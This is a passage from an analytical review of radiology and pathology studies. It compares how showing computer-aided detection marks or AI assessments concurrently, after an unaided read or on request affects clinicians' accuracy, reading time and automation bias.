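*Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules* describes a similar result with low-dose scans from 40 patients who had cancer elsewhere in the body. Eight readers, from interns to experienced radiologists, found 44% of nodules unaided, 65% with concurrent reading and 67% with second reading. False positives rose from 2.7 per scan unaided to 4.1 with either timing. Average reading times were 235 seconds unaided, 165 with concurrent reading and 294 with second reading. Again, every reader did the second-read session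 last, after reading the same scans twice.

AuntMinnie reports another comparison in which concurrent and second-read display gave similar results. Radiologists' sensitivity for nodules rose by up to 20% with concurrent marks and up to 20.5% with second-read marks, while specificity fell by an average of 1.6% and 2.3%, respectively.

### What the meta-analysis adds

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of seven studies of lung nodule detection. In the three studies with enough data to pool, assistance raised sensitivity by about 14 points on average. However, the researchers could not run a direct statistical comparison of concurrent and second reading.

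Singh and colleagues report assisted sensitivity of 80% to 84% in the concurrent studies and 38% to 86% in the second-read studies. The difference in ranges does not mean that concurrent reading is more reliable. Readers in the study at the bottom of the second-read range found only 21% of nodules unaided, and Singh and colleagues note that the concurrent studies used more recent software.

The pooled reading times are also unreliable. Second reading added 78 seconds (interval −58 to 213). Concurrent reading changed the time by −11 seconds, but the interval, −499 to 476, is too wide for the estimate to be useful. That estimate combines only two studies. In the 2021 study, concurrent marks saved 32 seconds. In the Verona study, they appear to add 60 seconds because residents' times are compared with those of more senior radiologists.

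The seven studies date from 2010 to 2022, and recent studies mostly test whether AI helps rather than when to show it. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 of which compared clinicians working with and without AI. The direct evidence on lung nodules still fits its description in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, the European guide from 2023. The guide called the evidence limited and varied, and noted that concurrent reading was faster in several studies, with minimally poorer performance.

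### Breast images

An experiment with simulated breast masses separated the effect of timing from the effect of how much the software detects that the reader misses. The researchers added the masses to 100 normal mammograms, making one set with faint masses and another with clearer ones. Software found 74% of the faint masses, compared with 42% for seven readers working alone, and 71% of the clearer ones, compared with 75% for the readers.

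On the faint masses, sensitivity rose to 54% with second reading and 59% with concurrent reading. On the clear masses, it rose to 79% and 80%, respectively. The researchers concluded that the software's sensitivity relative to the reader's matters more than when its output is shown.

Concurrent reading had a 5-point lead on the faint masses (1 to 10), contrary to the usual pattern on CT. But those figures include only findings that readers scored at 50 or more out of 100 for suspicion. When the researchers counted every finding, readers found 71% of the faint masses with second reading and 70% with concurrent reading. So readers noted about as many masses either way, but gave more of them scores below 50 in a second read. They may have been reluctant to give a high score to something they had just passed over.

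A breast ultrasound study by Lev Barinov and colleagues in the *Journal of Digital Imaging* suggests a similar reluctance. Three radiologists read 500 images, and software offered a judgement of the abnormality either with the image or after an unaided reading. O'Connor reports in *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* that the radiologists' assessments moved less from their unaided ones when the advice came after the unaided reading. Concurrent advice also made the radiologists agree more with each other.

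Barinov and colleagues attribute the smaller shift to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be right, but a smaller shift is a fault only when the advice is better than the reader's first judgement. Greater agreement is not clearly a benefit either, since radiologists can also agree by following the same wrong advice. With three readers, the study is too small to show which timing generally leads to better decisions.

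The table brings together the direct comparisons that have figures for accuracy. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Images and readers | Measure | Unaided | Concurrent | Second read | Seconds per case (unaided / concurrent / second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel CT, 10 readers, 25 scans | AUC | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | concurrent 174 shorter than second |
| Bowel CT, 16 readers, 112 patients | gain in sensitivity per patient | – | +4.5 points | +7.0 points | – |
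| Lung CT, 4 readers, 50 scans | sensitivity, nodules over 4 mm | 68% | 68% | 75% | 294 / 274 / 337 |
| Lung CT, 4 readers, 100 scans (Verona; different people for concurrent) | sensitivity | 74% | – | 86% | 135 / 195 / 330 |
| Low-dose lung CT, 4 readers, 48 patients | figure of merit | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | concurrent shorter than second |
| Lung CT, 6 readers, 50 scans | figure of merit | – | 0.70 | 0.72 | – / 132 / 210 |
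| Lung CT, 6 readers, 150 scans | sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 82% | 156 / 124 / 197 |
| Low-dose lung CT, 8 readers, 40 scans | sensitivity | 44% | 65% | 67% | 235 / 165 / 294 |
| Mammograms with faint simulated masses, 7 readers, 100 images | sensitivity | 42% | 59% | 54% | – |
| Mammograms with clear simulated masses, 7 readers, 100 images | sensitivity | 75% | 80% | 79% | – |

### Why the results differ

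Chance could account for much of the disagreement. In Matsumoto's earlier study, the difference between the two timings varied from reader to reader with a standard deviation of about 0.06. With four readers, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to reliably detect a true difference of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 40 such readers, and no study in the table had more than 16. A non-significant result from six readers therefore does not show that the two timings are equally good.

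The quality of the software affects how much marks help. Marks also help weaker readers more, as in the experiment with simulated masses. Nair and colleagues saw the same pattern when radiographers supplied the marks. One radiologist's detection rate rose from 62% of nodules without the marks to 85% with them, while another's rose from 89% to 90%.

Whether software quality determines which timing works better is less clear. In the two lung studies with newer software, concurrent reading achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from second reading. In the 2011 bowel study it achieved about two-thirds, and in the experiment with four radiologists and 50 chest scans it achieved none. This may be because readers search less carefully outside concurrent marks, which does less harm when the marks cover most of the abnormalities. But Matsumoto's group found almost no difference between the two timings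 with software that missed about 40% of nodules.

The effect of timing might also depend on experience. In *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules*, the two experienced radiologists found 71% of nodules with second reading and 66% with concurrent reading, while for interns and residents the two timings differed by about one percentage point. Experienced radiologists may lose more by letting the marks direct their search. But this evidence comes from only two radiologists, who also made more false positives with second reading. The 2021 study found no significant difference between timings for either junior or senior readers.

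Second reading's small lead may also come from the extra time radiologists spend on each case, rather than from the later appearance of the marks. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a condition in which readers finish a case, then search it again for the same extra time without software. None of the comparisons in the table included this condition.

### A second person instead of software

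A hospital could also spend the extra time on another reader. Steven Schalekamp and colleagues compared CAD with a second reader in a study of 12 readers and 300 chest X-rays, 111 of which showed a nodule. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that sensitivity, averaged over specificities from 80% to 100%, was 64% for one reader, 67.8% for one reader combined with CAD and 73.1% for two readers.

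The readers never saw the software's marks. The researchers averaged the suspicion scores of two readers, or of a reader and the software, for the same place on the image. The result therefore applies to software as an independent reader, not to concurrent display. At that level of specificity, the software alone had a sensitivity of 35%, below the worst reader's 46%. Even so, AuntMinnieEurope notes that readers gained more from pairing with the software than with a weak colleague, which suggests that the software's mistakes differed from theirs.

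Software has compared better with a second person on CT scans. In *Pulmonary nodules on multi-detector row CT scans* (2005), three radiologists independently read scans from 20 patients. The paper concludes that CAD, set to allow three false positives per scan, added more nodules to a radiologist's findings than a second radiologist did. A plausible reason is that a small nodule on one of hundreds of slices is easy to overlook, so two people often miss the same one, while software examines every slice.

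### Why makers turned to concurrent display

The many slices in a scan make nodules easy to overlook and also make second reading slow. In *The CADIMPACT Study* (Neri, 2009), an unaided reading of a bowel scan took 5 minutes 48 seconds on average, and checking the marks afterwards added 1 minute 50 seconds, or about a third.

Breast tomosynthesis has the same difficulty. Conant, Toledano and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it takes almost twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram because the radiologist scrolls through a stack of images. A second read would require going back through the stack. Marks shown from the start can serve as bookmarks during the first read. In the product they tested, clicking on an outline opens the slice on which the software detected the abnormality. A maker can then offer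 clinics shorter reading times, which are presumably easier to sell than better detection that takes longer.

Benedikt, Boatsman and colleagues (2018), in *Concurrent Computer-Aided Detection Improves Reading Time of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, tested software that copies suspicious areas from the slices into a single summary image. Twenty radiologists read 240 cases with and without it. Reading was 29% faster with the software, and accuracy hardly changed. Sensitivity went from 84.7% to 87.1% and specificity from 52.7% to 50.9%, but either change could be due to chance.

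Conant and colleagues found a larger benefit with a newer product. Twenty-four radiologists read 260 cases, 65 of them with cancer, in two sessions at least four weeks apart. With the software, average reading time fell from 64.1 to 30.4 seconds, AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.852, sensitivity from 77.0% to 85.0%, and specificity from 62.7% to 69.6%. In one case, 6 radiologists found an 8 mm cancer without the software and 18 found it with the software.

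Second-read display cannot produce this rise in specificity if radiologists follow the rule that marks may add findings but not remove them. With concurrent display, a low score or the absence of a mark can lead a radiologist not to recall a healthy woman. It could also lead a radiologist not to recall a woman with cancer, although that did not happen often enough here to lower average sensitivity.

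The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic, because a quarter of the study's cases had cancer and the radiologists knew they were being timed and had no earlier images or patient histories. The manufacturer, iCAD, paid for the study and employed four of its seven authors. More importantly, both tomosynthesis studies compared concurrent AI with no AI, not with second-read AI, so they don't show which timing is better.

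### Whether the time savings last

Results from routine clinical practice are mixed. In a randomised trial of lung screening, ten radiologists read 447 people's scans with AI and 464 people's scans without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* reports that readings with AI took 15 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not significant. Radiologists with AI found more nodules and recommended twice as many follow-up scans.

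Median reporting time for chest CT examinations at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes after the hospital introduced AI. AuntMinnie describes the comparison, which covered 19,190 examinations from before the introduction and 20,133 from afterwards. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the time saved depended strongly on the reader. Other changes at the hospital over those years could have contributed to the saving, a possibility that is less of a concern in a randomised trial.

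AI can also speed up reading without improving accuracy. In a chest X-ray study reported in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, three of five radiologists were faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, but overall accuracy did not improve. Some radiologists were less accurate with certain software because of extra false positives. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time fell from 6 to 3 seconds with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

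## How computer marks change where radiologists look, and what they then miss

Average accuracy can hide harm from marking software. Readers may find more of the cancers the software marks and fewer of those it leaves unmarked, so the total number they find barely changes. British researchers found signs of this in mammogram readers around 2004. It is much less clear whether showing the marks at a different time would prevent it, because most of the experiments showed them at only one point, and the clearest test of timing used students.

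### Why an unmarked cancer is at risk

A mark draws the radiologist's attention to one place, which can leave less for the rest of the image. If the software marks a harmless spot in the right breast, the radiologist may never look properly at a faint cancer in the left. Marks can also affect how radiologists judge something they have already seen. A radiologist who notices a doubtful mass may call it harmless because the software did not mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place.

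It is often reasonable to treat the absence of marks as evidence of health. Take 1,000 women again, 5 of whom have cancer. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and also puts false marks on 83% of examinations, whether or not the woman has cancer:

- healthy women with no marks: 995 × 0.17 = 169
- women with cancer and no marks: 5 × 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.085
- chance of cancer when there are no marks: about 1 in 2,000

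The chance for all 1,000 women is 1 in 200, so a radiologist has some reason to relax when no marks appear. But the 90% figure is for cancers in general. The software had marked only 17% of the cancers found later in Gilbert and colleagues' study. For cancers like those, the absence of marks should lower a radiologist's suspicion by only about a sixth.

Radiologists may not make this kind of allowance. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from the software's output and its error rates. They took its false-alarm rate into account when the result was positive but not when it was negative.

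### Mammograms rich in cancers the software missed

The British evidence began with a trial led by Paul Taylor, in which 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. The marks had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. The software failed to mark about 16 of the 60 cancers correctly, which was too few cases to show how readers respond to its misses.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 new cases in which the software missed many more cancers. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11 cases, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with CAD and recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76%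 with CAD in that trial.

To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD. These readers recalled 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Cases | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
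| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the women whose cancers had no marks, and readers without CAD recalled 54%. For cancers where CAD had marked only other areas, the figures were 55% and 67%.

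Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with CAD also did worse on correctly marked cancers and better on healthy women, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap of 9 points on correctly marked cancers could be chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it from the other gaps leaves 4 points for cancers with marks elsewhere and 16 points for cancers with no marks. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for cancers with no marks. A lack of qualified readers is unlikely to explain the CAD group's lower scores on cancers, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 readers without CAD.

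The readers' earlier experience had given them reason to trust the software. In each 60-case set of the original trial, 1 or 2 of the examinations without marks showed cancer, and 6 to 11 were healthy. At most a quarter of unmarked examinations therefore showed cancer, compared with a third in the new set. The researchers had deliberately made the new set look like the old ones, and some readers noticed no change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The experiment thus shows what may happen when software gets worse without its users knowing.

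The researchers had told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, which were on a separate paper printout. Readers did not have to record an unaided decision first, so nothing enforced that order. The instruction alone evidently did not keep readers from missing cancers that the computer had left unmarked.

### Which readers the marks helped

Taylor's trial was well suited to a second analysis, because every reader had judged every case both ways. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill, also without CAD, as

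skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers used logistic regression, a method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a woman with a cancer of a given difficulty. They did this separately for readings with and without marks, and took the difference as the effect of the marks.

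The marks appeared to help weaker readers with easy cancers and to hinder the strongest readers with hard ones. With CAD, the 44 readers whose skill was below 0.65 recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The other six recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7), which at least half of all readers had missed without CAD. The software correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones.

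In numbers of decisions, the two effects are roughly

- gained: 44 readers × 45 cancers × 0.016 = 32
- lost: 6 readers × 15 cancers × 0.145 = 13

CAD could plausibly cause strong readers to miss more hard cancers than it causes other readers to miss, because strong readers find more of them without it. Without CAD, the six strongest readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers, and the others recalled 29%.

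But some of the top group's fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme on a second measurement. Readers got into that group partly through skill and partly through luck in the session without CAD, and the luck would not carry over to the session with it. The group's 40% fell to about 26% with CAD, close to what the other readers managed without it. Povyakalo and colleagues think regression to the mean had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. However, the p-value was 0.08, which is weak reassurance. They also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effect changed, and only six readers were on one side. Taylor's team had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. That CAD harms strong readers is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs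 a study designed to test it.

Harm to unmarked cancers could cancel out the benefit of correct marks even though unmarked cancers are few. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks 90% of cancers, 4.5 cancers get a correct mark and 0.5 do not. When Alberdi and colleagues' readers used CAD, they recalled 12 to 21 percentage points fewer of the visible cancers that lacked a correct mark. At that rate, clinics would miss an additional 0.06 to 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Correct marks would have to raise detection of the other 4.5 cancers by about 1.3 to 2.3 points to offset this. The gain of 1.6 points among weaker readers is about that size, so the trial's finding of no average effect is not surprising.

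Two American studies by Zheng and colleagues also suggest that computer marks can mislead readers. The first, from 2001, compared readings of mammograms with marks of differing accuracy. Povyakalo and colleagues regard its results as strong evidence that incorrect marks bias readers. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite the second, from 2004, in which marks seemed to reduce the detection of cancers in unmarked areas. They caution that this study had few radiologists and that cancer was common in its test set.

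### What radiologists' eyes do when AI marks the image

Eye tracking can show whether marks change where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists from 10 institutions. The radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, both with and without marks and scores from the AI product Transpara. According to RSNA, the tracker used reflections of infrared light from the eyes to calculate where on the screen each radiologist was looking.

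Radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it, counting a part as covered if their gaze had rested within 2.5 degrees of it. With AI, they spent longer looking at the cancers, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4, and total reading time hardly changed. They first looked at a cancer after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 seconds without it, a difference that could be chance. So in this study the AI seems to have kept radiologists' eyes on suspicious places for longer, rather than getting them there faster.

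The radiologists were no less accurate when they covered less of the mammogram. AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 and sensitivity from 81.7% to 87.2%, though the gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient, which is fair when the AI is right. Radiologists can read a mammogram well while covering only a tenth of it because they also take in a good deal outside the small area at the centre of their gaze.

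The study could hardly have shown that AI makes radiologists miss the cancers it leaves unmarked, because the AI did so well on these cases. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who notes that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI. Wolfe adds that at one possible threshold it would have flagged every cancer while clearing half of the healthy women. To find out whether the narrower search makes radiologists miss more unmarked cancers, researchers would need to track their eyes on a set of cases like Alberdi and colleagues', with many cancers that the software misses.

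### Rare cancers and crowded test sets

Half of the women in both of those studies had cancer, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Part of this prevalence effect arises because people who expect to find nothing answer quickly, and some press the wrong key. But Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when they could correct a wrong key press, when the experimenter told them to slow down, and when they had to wait before answering. Eye tracking showed that in most misses they had stopped searching before their eyes reached the target.

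In one careful test, radiologists also missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to Kunar. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed a much smaller share.

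Other studies have found that prevalence has little or no effect in medical images. Kunar and colleagues cite one by Gur and colleagues (2003), in which changing the prevalence of several abnormalities barely changed AUC. This may not contradict Evans and colleagues. In laboratory experiments, rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target and has little effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. AUC measures only that ability, so it could stay constant while misses rise.

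Test sets enriched with cancers therefore exaggerate how often readers meet a cancer that the computer has left unmarked or marked wrongly. Alberdi and colleagues' readers met one in every three cases, whereas a radiologist in a screening clinic might meet one in about 2,000. Enriched sets may also understate how likely a radiologist is to miss such a cancer in the clinic, where it is much less expected.

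To study marks when targets are rare, researchers have mostly tested people without medical training, who can work through thousands of images. Some of these experiments don't use medical images. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they looked for a letter T among Ls, with marks on some of the letters. According to Kunar and colleagues, people missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. This comparison shows that marks help when they are right, but researchers need to compare readings with and without marks to show that they also do harm when they are wrong.

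Kunar and colleagues came closer to the clinical task by putting images of real masses into real mammograms. They trained volunteers to find either one particular cancer or a range of cancerous and benign masses. In the three of their five experiments that used marks, correct marks reduced misses. When volunteers searched for a range of masses, misplaced or missing marks increased both misses and false alarms. Volunteers were also more likely to misidentify a mass outside the marked area. The researchers call this over-reliance, meaning that people stop trusting their own search and make mistakes when the software does.

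The prevalence effect disappeared in the experiments that combined marks with a range of masses, so the harm from wrong marks does not always grow as targets become rarer. The harm did grow in a later letter-search experiment by Drew and colleagues (2020), which Kunar describes. Visual search may well work the same way in students and radiologists, but a student who has learned to recognise a few masses has much less reason than a radiologist to overrule a mark.

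### Does it help to show the marks later?

Alberdi and colleagues, Gommers and colleagues, and the 2017 experiments by Kunar and colleagues each tested only one timing for the marks, so their results can't show whether another would do less harm. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* gives the usual argument for showing the marks later, which is that second reading lets radiologists search as usual before they see the marks, while concurrent marks may change the search from the start.

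Kunar tested this directly in 2022. Twenty students each judged 1,000 mammograms with any marks shown from the start. They judged another 1,000 first without marks, then again after seeing any marks. In each set, 100 images contained a cancer. Of these, 60 had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy images also had a mark.

Students missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared from the start and 21% when they answered before seeing them, with no significant difference in false alarms. The benefit came from cancers with a mark in the wrong place. On correctly marked cancers, students did worse if they had answered first, missing 11% instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that they sometimes stuck to their first answer and dismissed a correct mark. For cancers with no mark, which students had to find unaided, there was no significant difference between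 the timings, though the data were too weak to rule one out.

Answering before seeing the marks may have helped students with wrongly marked cancers because they found the cancer on their first look, before a mark could draw their eyes elsewhere. That would also explain why answering first did little for unmarked cancers, where no mark could distract them under either timing. This explanation is simpler than Kunar's, which is that students took the mark as a sign that they had missed something. They spent only half a second on the second look, so they were clearly not searching the image again. Greater readiness to agree with wrong marks could also have produced the gain, because students did not have to point to the cancer. But false alarms on marked healthy images should then also have risen, and they did not.

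Kunar also let students choose whether to see the marks after giving a first answer. These students missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared at once, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. They usually chose not to see the marks, and they did not ask for them significantly more often when there was a cancer. People cannot easily tell when they need help, because someone who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to ask. Drew and colleagues (2020) found that showing marks only on request reduced the harm from wrong marks in a letter-search task, but they rewarded good results with points, which may have encouraged people to request the marks. They also did not directly compare this approach with showing marks at once.

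Expecting marks may still weaken the first search, as Du-Crow and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment suggested. Kunar argues that the 2022 results count against this worry, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Du-Crow and colleagues compared the first search with one in which marks never appeared, while Kunar compared final answers when marks were shown at two different times. A first search can be less thorough than an unaided one and still lead to better final answers than marks shown from the start. Du-Crow and colleagues' volunteers were not experts either, and they searched synthetic images.

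A study of 20 students is too little evidence for Kunar's recommendation that second reading be the default in all clinical settings, especially as second reading did not clearly keep readers from missing unmarked cancers. A better test would repeat the comparison with radiologists and track their eye movements. In July 2025, Gommers told AuntMinnie that the team was running eye-tracking studies to compare AI output shown as soon as an examination opens with output shown only on request.

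## Experiments in which the AI gave a wrong assessment

Many newer tools assess the whole case, for example as "abnormal" or as a category on a standard scale, and a radiologist can adopt that assessment without having found anything on the image. Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong assessments, usually by mixing them with correct ones without telling the clinicians. Clinicians followed many of the wrong assessments, sometimes on cases they had judged correctly on their own. Experienced clinicians usually did so less often. Adding explanations has had mixed results. Most of the experiments showed the assessment at only one point in the reading.

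### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Its lower categories indicate benign findings, and its highest indicate likely cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested category beside it. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

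| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either other group.

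The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and perhaps a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. The experiment had no unaided arm, so it can't show how much of the fall was harm. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Still, it is hard to see how they could be right less than 20% of the time when the suggestions were wrong unless they were following them. The experiment also didn't test showing the suggestion after an unaided reading, so the results don't show whether a later suggestion would have misled fewer of them.

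### Results kept on file, and boxes around the suspicious region

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include an unaided reading. Their radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, each time deciding whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the word "normal" or "abnormal" appeared in the corner of each X-ray, and the experimenter read the result aloud. Here too there was no real AI, and the researchers chose the results themselves, labeling 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy X-rays abnormal.

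In one session the experimenter said the AI results would not be saved, and in another that they would go on file. In the last session the results would again go on file, and a box outlined the suspicious region on each X-ray labelled abnormal. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who partly saw through the cover story. The table shows how often the other five were wrong on the 12 X-rays with planted errors.

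| Session | Cancers labelled normal: share missed | Healthy X-rays labelled abnormal: share sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results very probably caused the extra errors, because the same people had read the same X-rays without seeing those results. The unaided session always came first, but familiarity with the X-rays should have reduced errors in the later session. On the 78 X-rays with correct AI results, radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it.

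The evidence on record-keeping is weaker. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists avoid contradicting a result on file because agreeing looks safer if the case leads to a legal claim. But five radiologists made only 40 judgements on the 8 healthy X-rays, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points in false positives amounts to about two judgements. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the difference in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13). The effect could be larger in a clinic, since nobody in the experiment could be sued.

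The AI had labelled four cancers normal, so they had no box. Radiologists still missed fewer of them in the session with boxes. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which the radiologists could spend searching the X-rays without boxes. Memory is at least as plausible an explanation, because the session with boxes was always last and the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time.

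### Whether an explanation makes a wrong verdict more or less convincing

A box shows where the AI found something. A heatmap colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. This might help a radiologist notice when the output is based on irrelevant parts of the image, but it might also make a wrong output seem better supported than it is.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between phases. The AI was real, but the researchers, without telling the radiologists, moved its recommendation by one category in 30% of cases so that it was wrong but plausible.

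Radiologists saw the recommendation before making a decision in half of these altered cases and after an initial reading in the other half. Without heatmaps, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it came first, and changed a correct first impression to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. With heatmaps, these figures fell to 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%). The heatmaps therefore made wrong recommendations less persuasive. Pesapane's warning that an AI can make an error more persuasive is about algorithms that appear confident.

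The study may overstate how much heatmaps help, because the phase with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had seen the same cases twice. The way the researchers planted the errors may matter more. If they changed only the category and left the AI's heatmap unchanged, the heatmap would have fitted the original category better than the planted one, which could have alerted the radiologists. When an AI makes a real mistake, the same faulty calculation produces both the verdict and the heatmap. The interface in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also offered a heatmap, and most of the radiologists' ratings were still wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

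Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in 5, made no difference in 6 and made it worse in 2. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that most explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise a clinician's trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

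According to AuntMinnieEurope, a safer workflow may require radiologists to read unaided and document their impression before they see the AI's output, and might include training on common AI failures. The study did not test such a workflow. Its comparison of the two timings offers the proposal little support, since recommendations shown second misled radiologists almost as often as those shown first. However, the two counts are not directly comparable, because the count for recommendations shown first can include errors that radiologists would have made anyway, while the other includes only correct impressions that they abandoned.

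### Time pressure and experience

Pathologists often estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If the share is below about 25%, the sample may contain too little tumour DNA for direct sequencing, and the test may give a false negative. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The experts had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

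The researchers used a working AI and did not plant errors in its output. It had been trained on images from only one of the three collections in the test. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest, but on average it helped. Without a time limit, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points without AI and 11.7 with it. With a time limit, they were off by 15.3 and 12.2.

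In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, experts moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The study's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. It therefore isn't comparable to the 36% in Pesapane's study, which is a share of the cases with wrong advice. Some of the 38 may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because a person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes land on different sides of a threshold. No group in the study made both estimates unaided, so the study can't show how often this happened.

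To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each expert moved from the unaided estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The average was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). For an expert whose own estimate was 20% when the AI's was 40%, these averages give

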